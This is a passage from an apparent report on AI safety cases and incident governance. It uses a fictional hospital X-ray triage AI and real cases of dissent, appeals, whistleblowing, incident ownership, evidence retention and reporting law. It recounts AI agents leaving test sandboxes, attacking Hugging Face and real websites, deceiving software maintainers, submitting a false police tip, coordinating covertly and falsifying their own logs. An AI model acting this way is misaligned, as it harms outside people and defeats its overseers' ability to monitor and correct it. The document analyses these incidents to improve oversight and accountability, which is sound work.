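Article 86 gives people affected by some AI-assisted decisions a right to a clear explanation from the organisation that used the system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the system's use must be on a particular list of high-risk uses, which includes the triage of emergency patients. A tool that ranks routine chest X-rays would more likely count as high-risk because it is a medical device, and Article 86 does not cover systems that are high-risk for that reason. A patient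 in an EU hospital might therefore have no right to an explanation under it. Patients who do get an explanation still have to find somebody with the power to correct the decision.

The EU provisions are too new for useful figures on outcomes. In England, where the invented hospital is, a patient normally has 12 months to complain to the NHS and can take an unresolved complaint to an ombudsman. Because that route already exists, the hospital's main task is to make sure complaints staff can find out what the AI did.

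### Dissent at NASA and the US nuclear regulator

Two US agencies give employees a formal way to dispute safety decisions. NASA built much of its present system after the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts. Engineers had asked for pictures of possible wing damage, but managers had not obtained them. The investigators recommended a technical authority that did not take its funding or orders from the shuttle programme.

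NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, with their own chain of command up to the agency's head. A programme manager who wants to accept a remaining safety risk needs the formal agreement of these authorities. If the risk is to human life, the people who bear it, such as the astronauts, must also consent. Few other organisations ask for such consent. The hospital's patients cannot sign a safety case, but a patient representative could be present when the medical director accepts a doubt on their behalf.

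Anyone at NASA who thinks a decision is seriously wrong can file a formal dissent. Both sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and send it to the next level of management. The dissenter can take the dispute as high as the agency's head. NASA prefers to resolve a dispute with a technical authority before anyone acts. A manager may go ahead at risk before then, but the next level of the technical authority has to know about it. Writing down the agreed facts together is a practice worth copying because it often narrows the dispute. For instance, the hospital and the manufacturer agree that the 600 images appear on both lists.

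In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both recorded a "no-go" for the shuttle *Discovery*, because foam might break off its fuel tank. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them. The two officers did not press their objections, because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if the shuttle were damaged. *Discovery* launched in July and returned safely. One safe flight does not show that Griffin was right, but it was clear who had accepted the risk and who had opposed it.

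At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee can file a "differing professional opinion" against an established agency position. A three-member panel examines it, and the employee can propose candidates for one seat. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal to the agency's top executive. The panel adds some independence, but the manager who decides may run the office that took the disputed position.

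Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this process in 2013. He argued that new information about nearby earthquake faults put the plant outside the terms of its licence, and that it should shut down until its owner showed otherwise. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his final appeal in September 2014. The plant kept running throughout, so if he had been right, the public would have been exposed to the risk for more than a year. This is a strong argument for short deadlines or interim safeguards when the possible harm is severe.

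There are few public figures on how often such dissents succeed at either agency. The nuclear regulator publishes closed cases if the employee agrees, but even a complete record would be hard to interpret. It would leave out people who kept quiet, and a low success rate could mean either that managers ignore good objections or that they settle them informally before anyone files.

### The Post Office and Horizon

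The British Post Office had almost none of these protections for people who disputed its computer records. From 1999 it introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, into its branches. Horizon had bugs that made money appear to be missing. The Post Office held subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, responsible for the shortfalls. Its own investigators questioned them and its own lawyers prosecuted them.

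Courts convicted more than 900 people on the basis of Horizon data between 1999 and 2015, about 700 of them in cases that the Post Office brought. The public inquiry's first report, in July 2025, found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021 because the Post Office had failed to investigate properly and to disclose evidence about Horizon's faults. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing the remaining convictions.

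A subpostmaster who disputed a shortfall had to persuade the organisation that claimed the money. The Post Office told many subpostmasters that nobody else had a problem with Horizon. They could not examine the system's records, and the Post Office denied for years that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Parliament made this worse in 1999 by repealing a rule that had required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly. Courts then presumed that it was unless somebody produced evidence to the contrary, and only the Post Office and Fujitsu had that evidence.

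In 2012 the Post Office hired outside forensic accountants, Second Sight, who reported faults in Horizon the following year. In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, warned the Post Office that its main expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office ended Second Sight's work in 2015. It controlled the firm's access and contract, so it could stop the investigation when the findings became dangerous to it.

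A separate prosecutor would not have been enough. In Scotland the public prosecutor brought the cases, using evidence from the Post Office, and innocent people were still convicted. Anybody who hears a harmed person's appeal needs direct access to the system's logs and error reports. The panel should also see all complaints together, because 50 subpostmasters with the same unexplained shortfall are much stronger evidence of a bug than one.

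### Protecting people who object

An appeal process is of little use to employees if filing an appeal ends their career. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier AI developers. Developers may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports, update the reporting employee monthly, and pass reports to their directors at least quarterly.

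SB 53 also helps employees prove retaliation. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the Act protects only reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above the employee, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem, which leaves out an outside evaluator such as METR. The Act also counts a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, which excludes most of the harm that a hospital's AI could do.

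These limits bear on OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports the company's first statement, which was that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. In a longer statement on 9 October, OpenAI referred to a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described, denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and declined to debate the details because it generally keeps employment matters private. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces that statement.

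The fired researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that, according to Korbak, the company told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the three also wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

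They sent their open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports their claim that they had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives. The three also wrote that Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and had told an executive about it. They denied being the source of a press article about OpenAI's newer, harder-to-monitor models.

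Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence about former employees that it cannot fairly publish, and safety researchers can break confidentiality rules. But the company investigated the dispute, decided it and announced the result itself. Written reasons and a review by somebody outside its management would have made its account easier to believe and given the researchers something specific to answer. Under SB 53, Korbak's warnings to his managers might count as protected reports if they concerned a catastrophic risk. It would be harder to argue that the Act covers his conversations with METR, although he describes them as his job.

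Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may have discouraged others. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). This evidence is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute, but staff who do not know what their colleagues did wrong cannot know how to avoid it.

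The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to withdraw from METR. Six weeks later, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, though METR's first assessment was narrower than the one it had proposed. All three researchers objected to the terms. In thezvi's summary, their complaint is that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if Apollo Research's assessors are contacted by someone OpenAI has not approved, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This term matters particularly to a worried employee. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that no standards for such work exist yet.

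An owner who wants to hear bad news should let employees contact the appeal panel and outside assessors without going through a manager. The rules should list in advance what staff may share with assessors. If the owner wants to dismiss an employee who has raised a safety concern in the past year, someone outside the employee's management line should review the evidence first. The owner could still dismiss an employee who leaks trade secrets. The review would delay the dismissal by a week or two, and the owner could suspend the employee's access to sensitive files in the meantime.

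### The hospital's appeal

The manufacturer of the X-ray system appeals within ten working days, arguing that the appraiser was wrong to exclude the 600 images and that refusing all use is disproportionate when the AI missed none of the other 2,400. The panel consists of a radiologist, a statistician and a safety engineer from other hospitals, none of which uses the product.

The panel rejects the manufacturer's first ground and upholds the exclusion because the manufacturer still cannot show how the AI would have ranked the images before tuning.

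The second ground succeeds in part. The panel allows the hospital to use the AI if a second radiologist goes through the whole queue every evening. An urgent image that the AI puts near the end will then wait less than a day, so patients' safety no longer depends on an unproven miss rate. The second radiologist could still overlook something, and the medical director accepts that risk in writing.

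To have the restriction lifted, the panel also requires the hospital to collect 700 new urgent images, one per patient, with no misses. Six hundred would have been just enough, and the extra hundred allow for unusable images. The second reader decides which images are urgent without seeing where the AI ranked them, since the ranking might influence the answer. The software must stay the same throughout, because results from two versions could not support a claim about either.

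At 100 urgent images a week, this takes seven weeks, and the AI misses none. The 700 images alone would be weak evidence, because an AI that missed 2 in 1,000 would have about a 25% chance of missing none of them. Together with the 2,400 valid images from the original test, they give an upper bound on the miss rate of 3/3,100, or about 0.97 in 1,000, just under the hospital's limit. One miss would have raised the bound to about 1.5 in 1,000 and kept the restriction in place.

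The challengers check the new images against the manufacturer's tuning list, and the medical director lifts the restriction. The evening check ends, but the extra reader on Sundays stays because one radiologist still covers two sites that day.

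## Assigning responsibility for incidents in advance

With the restriction lifted, the hospital's radiologists again rely on the AI to set the order in which they read X-rays. If an urgent image goes unread, somebody has to act within hours. The hospital, the manufacturer and the IT department could each assume that one of the others is acting, unless the safety case has already divided the work among them.

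### Incidents and near misses

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses definitions from the OECD. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss is a hazard in which something went wrong and only a safeguard or luck prevented harm.

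The boundary between near misses and incidents is less clear in practice. METR (2026) described two attacks on its own systems as near misses. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, so the term fits. In March, however, attackers had stolen a key to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. Because METR lost money, this was a small incident under the OECD's definition. METR spent more on security after both attacks, so the label made little difference, but it would matter if it determined whether anyone outside the organization heard about the attack.

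An owner therefore needs definitions that the night staff can apply without discussion. At the hospital, an incident is an urgent image that waits more than a day because of the ranking. A near miss is an urgent image that the AI ranks low enough to wait that long, but that somebody happens to read in time. The hospital should count both, because the extra reader on Sundays may be masking mistakes that the AI makes every week.

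### Seven jobs, each with a holder and a deputy

| Job | What it involves | Who is usually best placed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | Switch it off, or restrict it enough to prevent more harm | Whoever runs it |
| Preserve evidence | Copy logs and records before anyone repairs, updates or deletes anything | Everyone who holds records |
| Warn those affected | Tell people what happened and what they can do about it | Whoever can reach them fastest |
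| Notify authorities | File the reports that the law requires, on time | Whoever the law names |
| Lead the investigation | Establish what happened and why | Someone outside the team that ran the system |
| Pay for repair | Cover the clean-up, extra staff and compensation | Whoever the contract or a court makes liable |
| Reopen the safety case | Decide which claims have failed and whether use can continue | The case's author and the decision-maker |

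The incident owner makes sure all seven jobs get done but need not do them personally. Each job needs a named person and a deputy, with telephone numbers, because incidents can start outside office hours. Two of the incidents described below began on a Saturday.

Whoever is responsible for stopping the system must be able to do it without asking permission. Software can help. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The company still needs someone on call to receive the alert and decide whether to stop other tests too.

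Some of the jobs conflict. Wiping a compromised machine stops an attack but destroys the record of it, so it is better to disconnect the machine and copy its contents first. The person who will have to pay should not lead the investigation, because its findings may determine how much they owe.

### Developers, deployers, evaluators, hosts and victims

An incident may involve up to five parties. The developer made the model, the deployer uses it, and an outside evaluator may be testing it. The host provides the servers or platform where the activity takes place. The victim suffers the harm and is often the only party without a plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* recounts that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company detected and contained them before anyone had publicly identified their source. Few other victims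 could have detected and contained such an intrusion.

Jobs are most likely to go undone where two organisations share a system. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing the transcripts, but the earliest incident dated from April.

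A fault at one evaluator can also affect several developers. On 29 July a misconfigured test at Irregular, a private security firm, gave OpenAI's models access to the public internet, where they exploited a real website as if it were part of the exercise. According to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*, Irregular had also reported related incidents involving other AI companies in the same test environment. OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing, including requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test.

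A contract between a developer and an evaluator or deployer can settle most of this:

- who may stop the system, and whom they have to tell
- who checks before each test whether the system can reach the internet
- how many hours each side has to inform the other of an incident
- whether the evaluator must warn its other clients
- which logs each side keeps, and for how long
- who pays for which kinds of fault, and who insures against them.

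A contract between a developer and a deployer binds only them, so victims can still claim from whoever is legally liable. A company with a legal duty to report an incident can hire someone else to file the report, but it usually remains responsible if the report is late.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler recommends that companies try to reconstruct from their existing logs what instructions, tools and credentials an agent had, whom it contacted, who approved its actions and what it left behind. This exercise would expose many gaps. A company that cannot do this before an incident will not manage it during one, but it can still ask for better logs in its next contract.

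### The AI Security Institute's incident

An evaluator can be the incident owner. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven AI models attack them. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that in 10 of 122 runs, agents left the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

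Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, well above the overall rate of 10 in 122. The runs were not independent, however, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

Anthropic and OpenAI had built the models, but AISI had set the task, allowed internet access, run the machines and arranged for the developers' misuse filters to be switched off. Most of the jobs therefore fell to AISI, and it did several of them quickly. On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. They then reviewed all 122 runs and contacted the people affected. GitHub, which hosted the software project, helped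 remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had approached.

But that hour began with the alert, and the agents had been active since Saturday. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, so it caught them through its general network monitoring. For three days, outsiders were protected mainly by the caution of people who did not know they were part of a test.

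Nobody was effectively responsible for reopening the safety case, either. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits in its report that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the internet or leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed these instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to complete legitimately. This explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in some runs with the right instructions.

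AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and evaluations designed on the assumption that a model may exceed its task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had made all three changes and could resume most of its evaluations. AISI owned the incident and, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also decided when its own tests were safe to restart.

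AISI led the investigation too. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. AISI (2026) notes that Anthropic carried out its own analysis.

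Two investigations are better than one here, since AISI might prefer to blame the model and Anthropic the test, but both organisations were involved in the incident. AISI announced in August that it planned for METR to conduct an independent review and was still working out the scope. METR does not appear to have published one by early December. If AISI had agreed the reviewer and the terms before it ran the tests, the review could have started in July.

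### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on Saturday 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The message read as if it came from a witness who had seen someone matching the description near the scene, but the page did not describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic interprets the transcript as the model producing example content and sees no sign that it was trying to deceive anyone.

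The model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms, as The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports. The police website marked the model's false tip as spam, and no investigator saw it.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

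Anthropic noticed the tip 72 days after it was sent and called the police nine days later. Once it knew, it had people responsible for several parts of the response. It ended the testing process, added a check for future tests, notified the agencies concerned and published an account. But it had no one who would promptly notice what the model was sending to real websites. The police could hardly have caught the problem themselves, because the tip looked like any other and their filter had set it aside.

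All seven jobs in the table start only after somebody has noticed the incident, so noticing should be an eighth job with its own holder. Apart from the tip, Anthropic was also late to find an incident from January. It had used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts of security tests, and found the three incidents it disclosed on 30 July. Anthropic later explained that this search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and found the January incident, the fourth, in them.

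The nine days are harder to judge, because Anthropic was also looking into other unintended actions, some of them on government websites, and may have wanted to understand them all before contacting anyone. But Anthropic needed only the date and text of the tip to make a first call to the police.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal. The Philadelphia police replied that their own safeguards had limited the impact and that this did not make the event less serious. The tip was a near miss, because with a different spam filter, detectives might have spent days looking for a suspect who did not exist. An owner has an interest in grading its incidents as minor, so the record should also include the view of whoever was affected.

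### What evidence to keep

An investigator can examine only what somebody has kept. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers of AI agents retain:

- complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component, including the model's written reasoning, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers
- documentation of the system and a log of changes for each version, covering training data, training methods and the software around the model
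- for each tool the agent used, what it tried to do, what came back, how it got access, what errors occurred and what state the tool was in before and after.

They should also be ready to let investigators rerun the event through secure access to the same version of the system. The incident report itself need only include the exact version, the settings that are not sensitive, a description of the tools, and logs with private information removed.

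Complete logs cost money to store and can expose users' private information. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest that an organisation keep logs for a default period and extend it if an incident needs investigating or if the agent does risky work such as handling money. They give the example of Anthropic, which in 2025 stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements with some approved customers to store nothing by default.

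Thirty days would be too short for incidents like those above. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip and about seven months to find the January incident. It still had the transcripts, but a deployer that deleted its logs after a month would have had none to examine. The retention period should be longer than the slowest detection the owner reasonably expects. At the hospital, a patient has 12 months to complain after learning of the harm, and may learn of it long after the X-ray, so two years would be a sensible minimum. The hospital should keep the staff rota as well as the AI's logs, because the rankings don't record whether anyone was there to read the images.

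### Reporting deadlines in the EU, California and New York

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| To whom | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office within the state's Department of Financial Services |
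| How fast | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |
| From when | In practice 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

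The EU dates reflect a postponement agreed in 2026. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but it concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules that define and govern those systems now start later. The Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The New York date also comes from amendments made in 2026. An owner should recheck all these dates before relying on them.

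Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete first report and add to it later, so uncertainty about the cause does not excuse a missed deadline. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider must also not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A well-intentioned overnight fix could therefore break the law. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

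California's law covers few of the events described so far. It defines a "critical safety incident" as, roughly, one of four things: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. On the published facts, the Philadelphia tip was none of these. AISI had no duty under the Act because it is an evaluator, not a developer.

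These deadlines all start when the company learns of the incident, so a company that detects an incident late can also report it late. If a 72-hour limit had applied to the tip, Anthropic would have had until 1 October to report an event from mid-July. An owner's plan should therefore set a target for detecting incidents as well as for reporting them, and cover near misses that no law requires anyone to report.

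The X-ray system would largely fall outside Article 73 even in an EU hospital. For AI that is a medical device, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and harm to patients is reported through the medical device reporting system. In England, the manufacturer reports serious incidents to the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, and the hospital must by law be open with patients harmed by an incident.

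### Six delayed X-rays

Ten weeks after the restriction ends, the AI has ranked 1,000 urgent images in normal use. Six of them waited more than a day, although the claimed rate in the safety case is below 1 in 1,000.

Bad luck is unlikely to explain this many delays. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the number of delays would follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, in which the chance of exactly k delays is e⁻¹/k!. Adding up the chances of zero to five delays and subtracting the total from 1 gives the chance of six or more, which is about 0.0006. That would happen about once in 1,700 such periods, so the hospital has to reopen the case.

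The calculation assumes that the delays are independent. If all six happened on one Sunday when the extra reader was ill, 0.06% would be far too low. But the argument that the real queue moves like the test queue would then have failed, so the hospital would have to reopen the case anyway.

The hospital should not have waited for six delays. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, four or more delays would occur only about 2% of the time. Had the hospital decided in advance to reopen the case at the fourth delay, it would have acted after about six weeks, assuming the delays were spread evenly. A single delay that seriously harms a patient should also be enough to reopen the case.

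Switching the ranking off would probably delay even more patients, so the head of radiology brings back the evening check instead. The other jobs fall as follows:

| Job | Holder | Deputy | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the incident | Head of the quality department | Clinical safety officer | Counts delays and near misses every week |
| Stop or restrict the system | Head of radiology | Radiologist on duty | Restores the evening check the same day |
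| Preserve evidence | Imaging IT manager | IT manager on call | Copies rankings, reading times and rotas, and blocks software updates |
| Warn those affected | Patient safety lead | Each patient's consultant | Has the six patients' care reviewed at once and tells them about the delay |
| Notify authorities | Manufacturer's regulatory manager; the hospital's clinical safety officer for its own reports | A named colleague at each organisation | Checks whether any patient suffered serious harm |
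| Lead the investigation | A safety specialist from another hospital | A consultant from outside radiology | Asks for the preserved records |
| Pay for repair | Hospital's finance director | Deputy finance director | Pays for the evening reader now and settles the bill later |
| Reopen the safety case | Clinical safety officers at the hospital and the manufacturer | A second trained officer at each | Mark the main claim as unsupported |

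The medical director still decides whether the ranking may continue and on what terms. Blocking updates preserves the version under investigation, but it also blocks security patches. The director may therefore have to allow an urgent patch once the IT manager has saved a copy of the old version.

The contract makes the manufacturer pay for software faults and the hospital for staffing faults. Nobody yet knows which caused the delays. If the hospital waited to find out before paying for the evening reader, it would save a few weeks' wages, but more patients might wait too long.

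The manufacturer also has to warn the other hospitals that use the same software. Each may have seen one delay in its first 1,000 urgent images and attributed it to chance. That would be reasonable for any one of them, since a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce at least one delay 63% of the time. Only the manufacturer can collect the counts from all its customers and see whether this hospital's six delays are part of a larger problem.

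## Investigating an incident when the owner holds the evidence

The investigator of the six delayed X-rays comes from another hospital and has no stake in the answer, but has to rely on evidence held by the hospital where the delays happened and the software manufacturer. Whichever of them was at fault will have to pay. The hospital has the staff rotas and reading times, the manufacturer has the software and its logs, and both employ the people who know what happened. The problem is worse at a frontier AI company, because one organisation usually holds nearly all the evidence.

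An owner can influence an investigation without destroying evidence. It can choose which dates are examined, hand over only a sample of the records, or supply everything too late for investigators to read it.

### How aviation separates investigators from everyone else

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents but doesn't operate or regulate aircraft. It was once part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, so it can criticise the regulator as freely as it criticises airlines.

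The NTSB can demand documents and testimony, and operators must preserve wreckage and records for it. It still needs airlines and manufacturers to lend it engineers, because nobody else knows the aircraft as well, but the board leads the investigation and writes the report. The companies are not allowed to send lawyers or insurers to take part.

The report explains why the accident happened and recommends changes, but it does not assign blame. Under international rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and people are more likely to admit mistakes if their answers will not determine who pays. Courts decide on compensation, prosecutors on criminal charges, and the FAA on fines and licences. US law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use many of the facts it gathers. Excluding the conclusions also protects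 the companies, because the board may determine a probable cause on weaker evidence than a court would require.

Investigators cannot use legal powers to recover evidence that nobody kept. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024, Boeing could not find records of who had worked on the panel, and its security cameras had recorded over the footage.

### The attack on Hugging Face

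In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents in an environment meant to cut them off from the internet and from one another. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

Many of the problems turned out to have no legitimate solution. Agents stuck on them began leaving messages for one another, got onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

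Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal systems, and a day later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its records contained the name of an OpenAI server. The companies made the connection by comparing records, and OpenAI announced it on 21 July.

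### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on 26 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who doubts that developers should write safety cases, worked under contract to METR.

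The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the evidence came from the last week. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to examine seven questions, which were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question, and the investigators concluded that impossible problems had pushed agents towards cheating. But none of the questions covered whether OpenAI's supervision had contributed, and the effectiveness of its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were all out of scope.

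OpenAI chose 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. But its agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that the outside investigation did not cover these attacks, although they may matter more for judging whether a company can control its agents.

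The investigators' main evidence was a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. The original plan was for two days on site, and OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts during that visit. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took messages that agents had left for one another and searched the set for the agents that wrote them. They could find the writers of only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

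It then invited the investigators back and gave them many more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them and probably identified the agents that wrote six more. With one failure in 100, the 95% upper bound on the share of messages from missing agents is 4.7%, which is consistent with the investigators' estimate that the agents in the set produced well over 95% of the messages. Some transcripts had gaps, so the set captured only a little over 90% of the activity.

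The extra visits changed the findings. The investigators learned that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They did not discover until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications they found were small tests, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. An owner should therefore store its logs where the system under investigation cannot reach them.

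Three other limits affected the work:

- **The main model was unavailable.** OpenAI (2026) had deactivated and encrypted it, and its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the model had done but could not test what it would do in slightly different circumstances.
- **AI did most of the reading.** Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered some of the attackers. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. They could not rule out that it had lied to them, but without AI they could not have done the work in the time they had.
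- **OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public.** It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. They were free to describe the scope and terms of their work, and stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### Whether the investigation was independent

Some critics deny that the investigation was independent. They argue that OpenAI could cut passages, refuse future access and stop supplying free computing, and that nobody in another industry would call such an arrangement independent. They also think three people were too few, and object to the narrow questions and to the use of GPT-5.6 Sol to judge models like itself.

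Wijk and colleagues reply that OpenAI answered their questions openly, gave them more data when they asked, and set an excellent precedent by bringing them in early. They stand by their conclusions, but disclose that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns influenced some decisions in drafting, editing and redacting the report. OpenAI's feedback also led them to change its emphasis and tone.

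That admission is a reason to trust their honesty and to read their wording with care. The findings on the agents' behaviour are unflattering to OpenAI, and the message-tracing check is good evidence that the company did not hide most of the relevant transcripts. The choice of subject was much less independent than the findings. Readers can learn a great deal from the report about what the agents did, but its silence about OpenAI's management does not imply approval.

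The worry about future access is reasonable, because OpenAI had no obligation to let anyone in. A company that expects harsh criticism for allowing only a limited investigation may prefer to allow none. But if investigators soften their reports to keep companies cooperating, the public cannot tell by how much. As a safeguard, investigators could deposit their first full draft with a third party, who could later check whether the changes altered its conclusions.

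### OpenAI's own report

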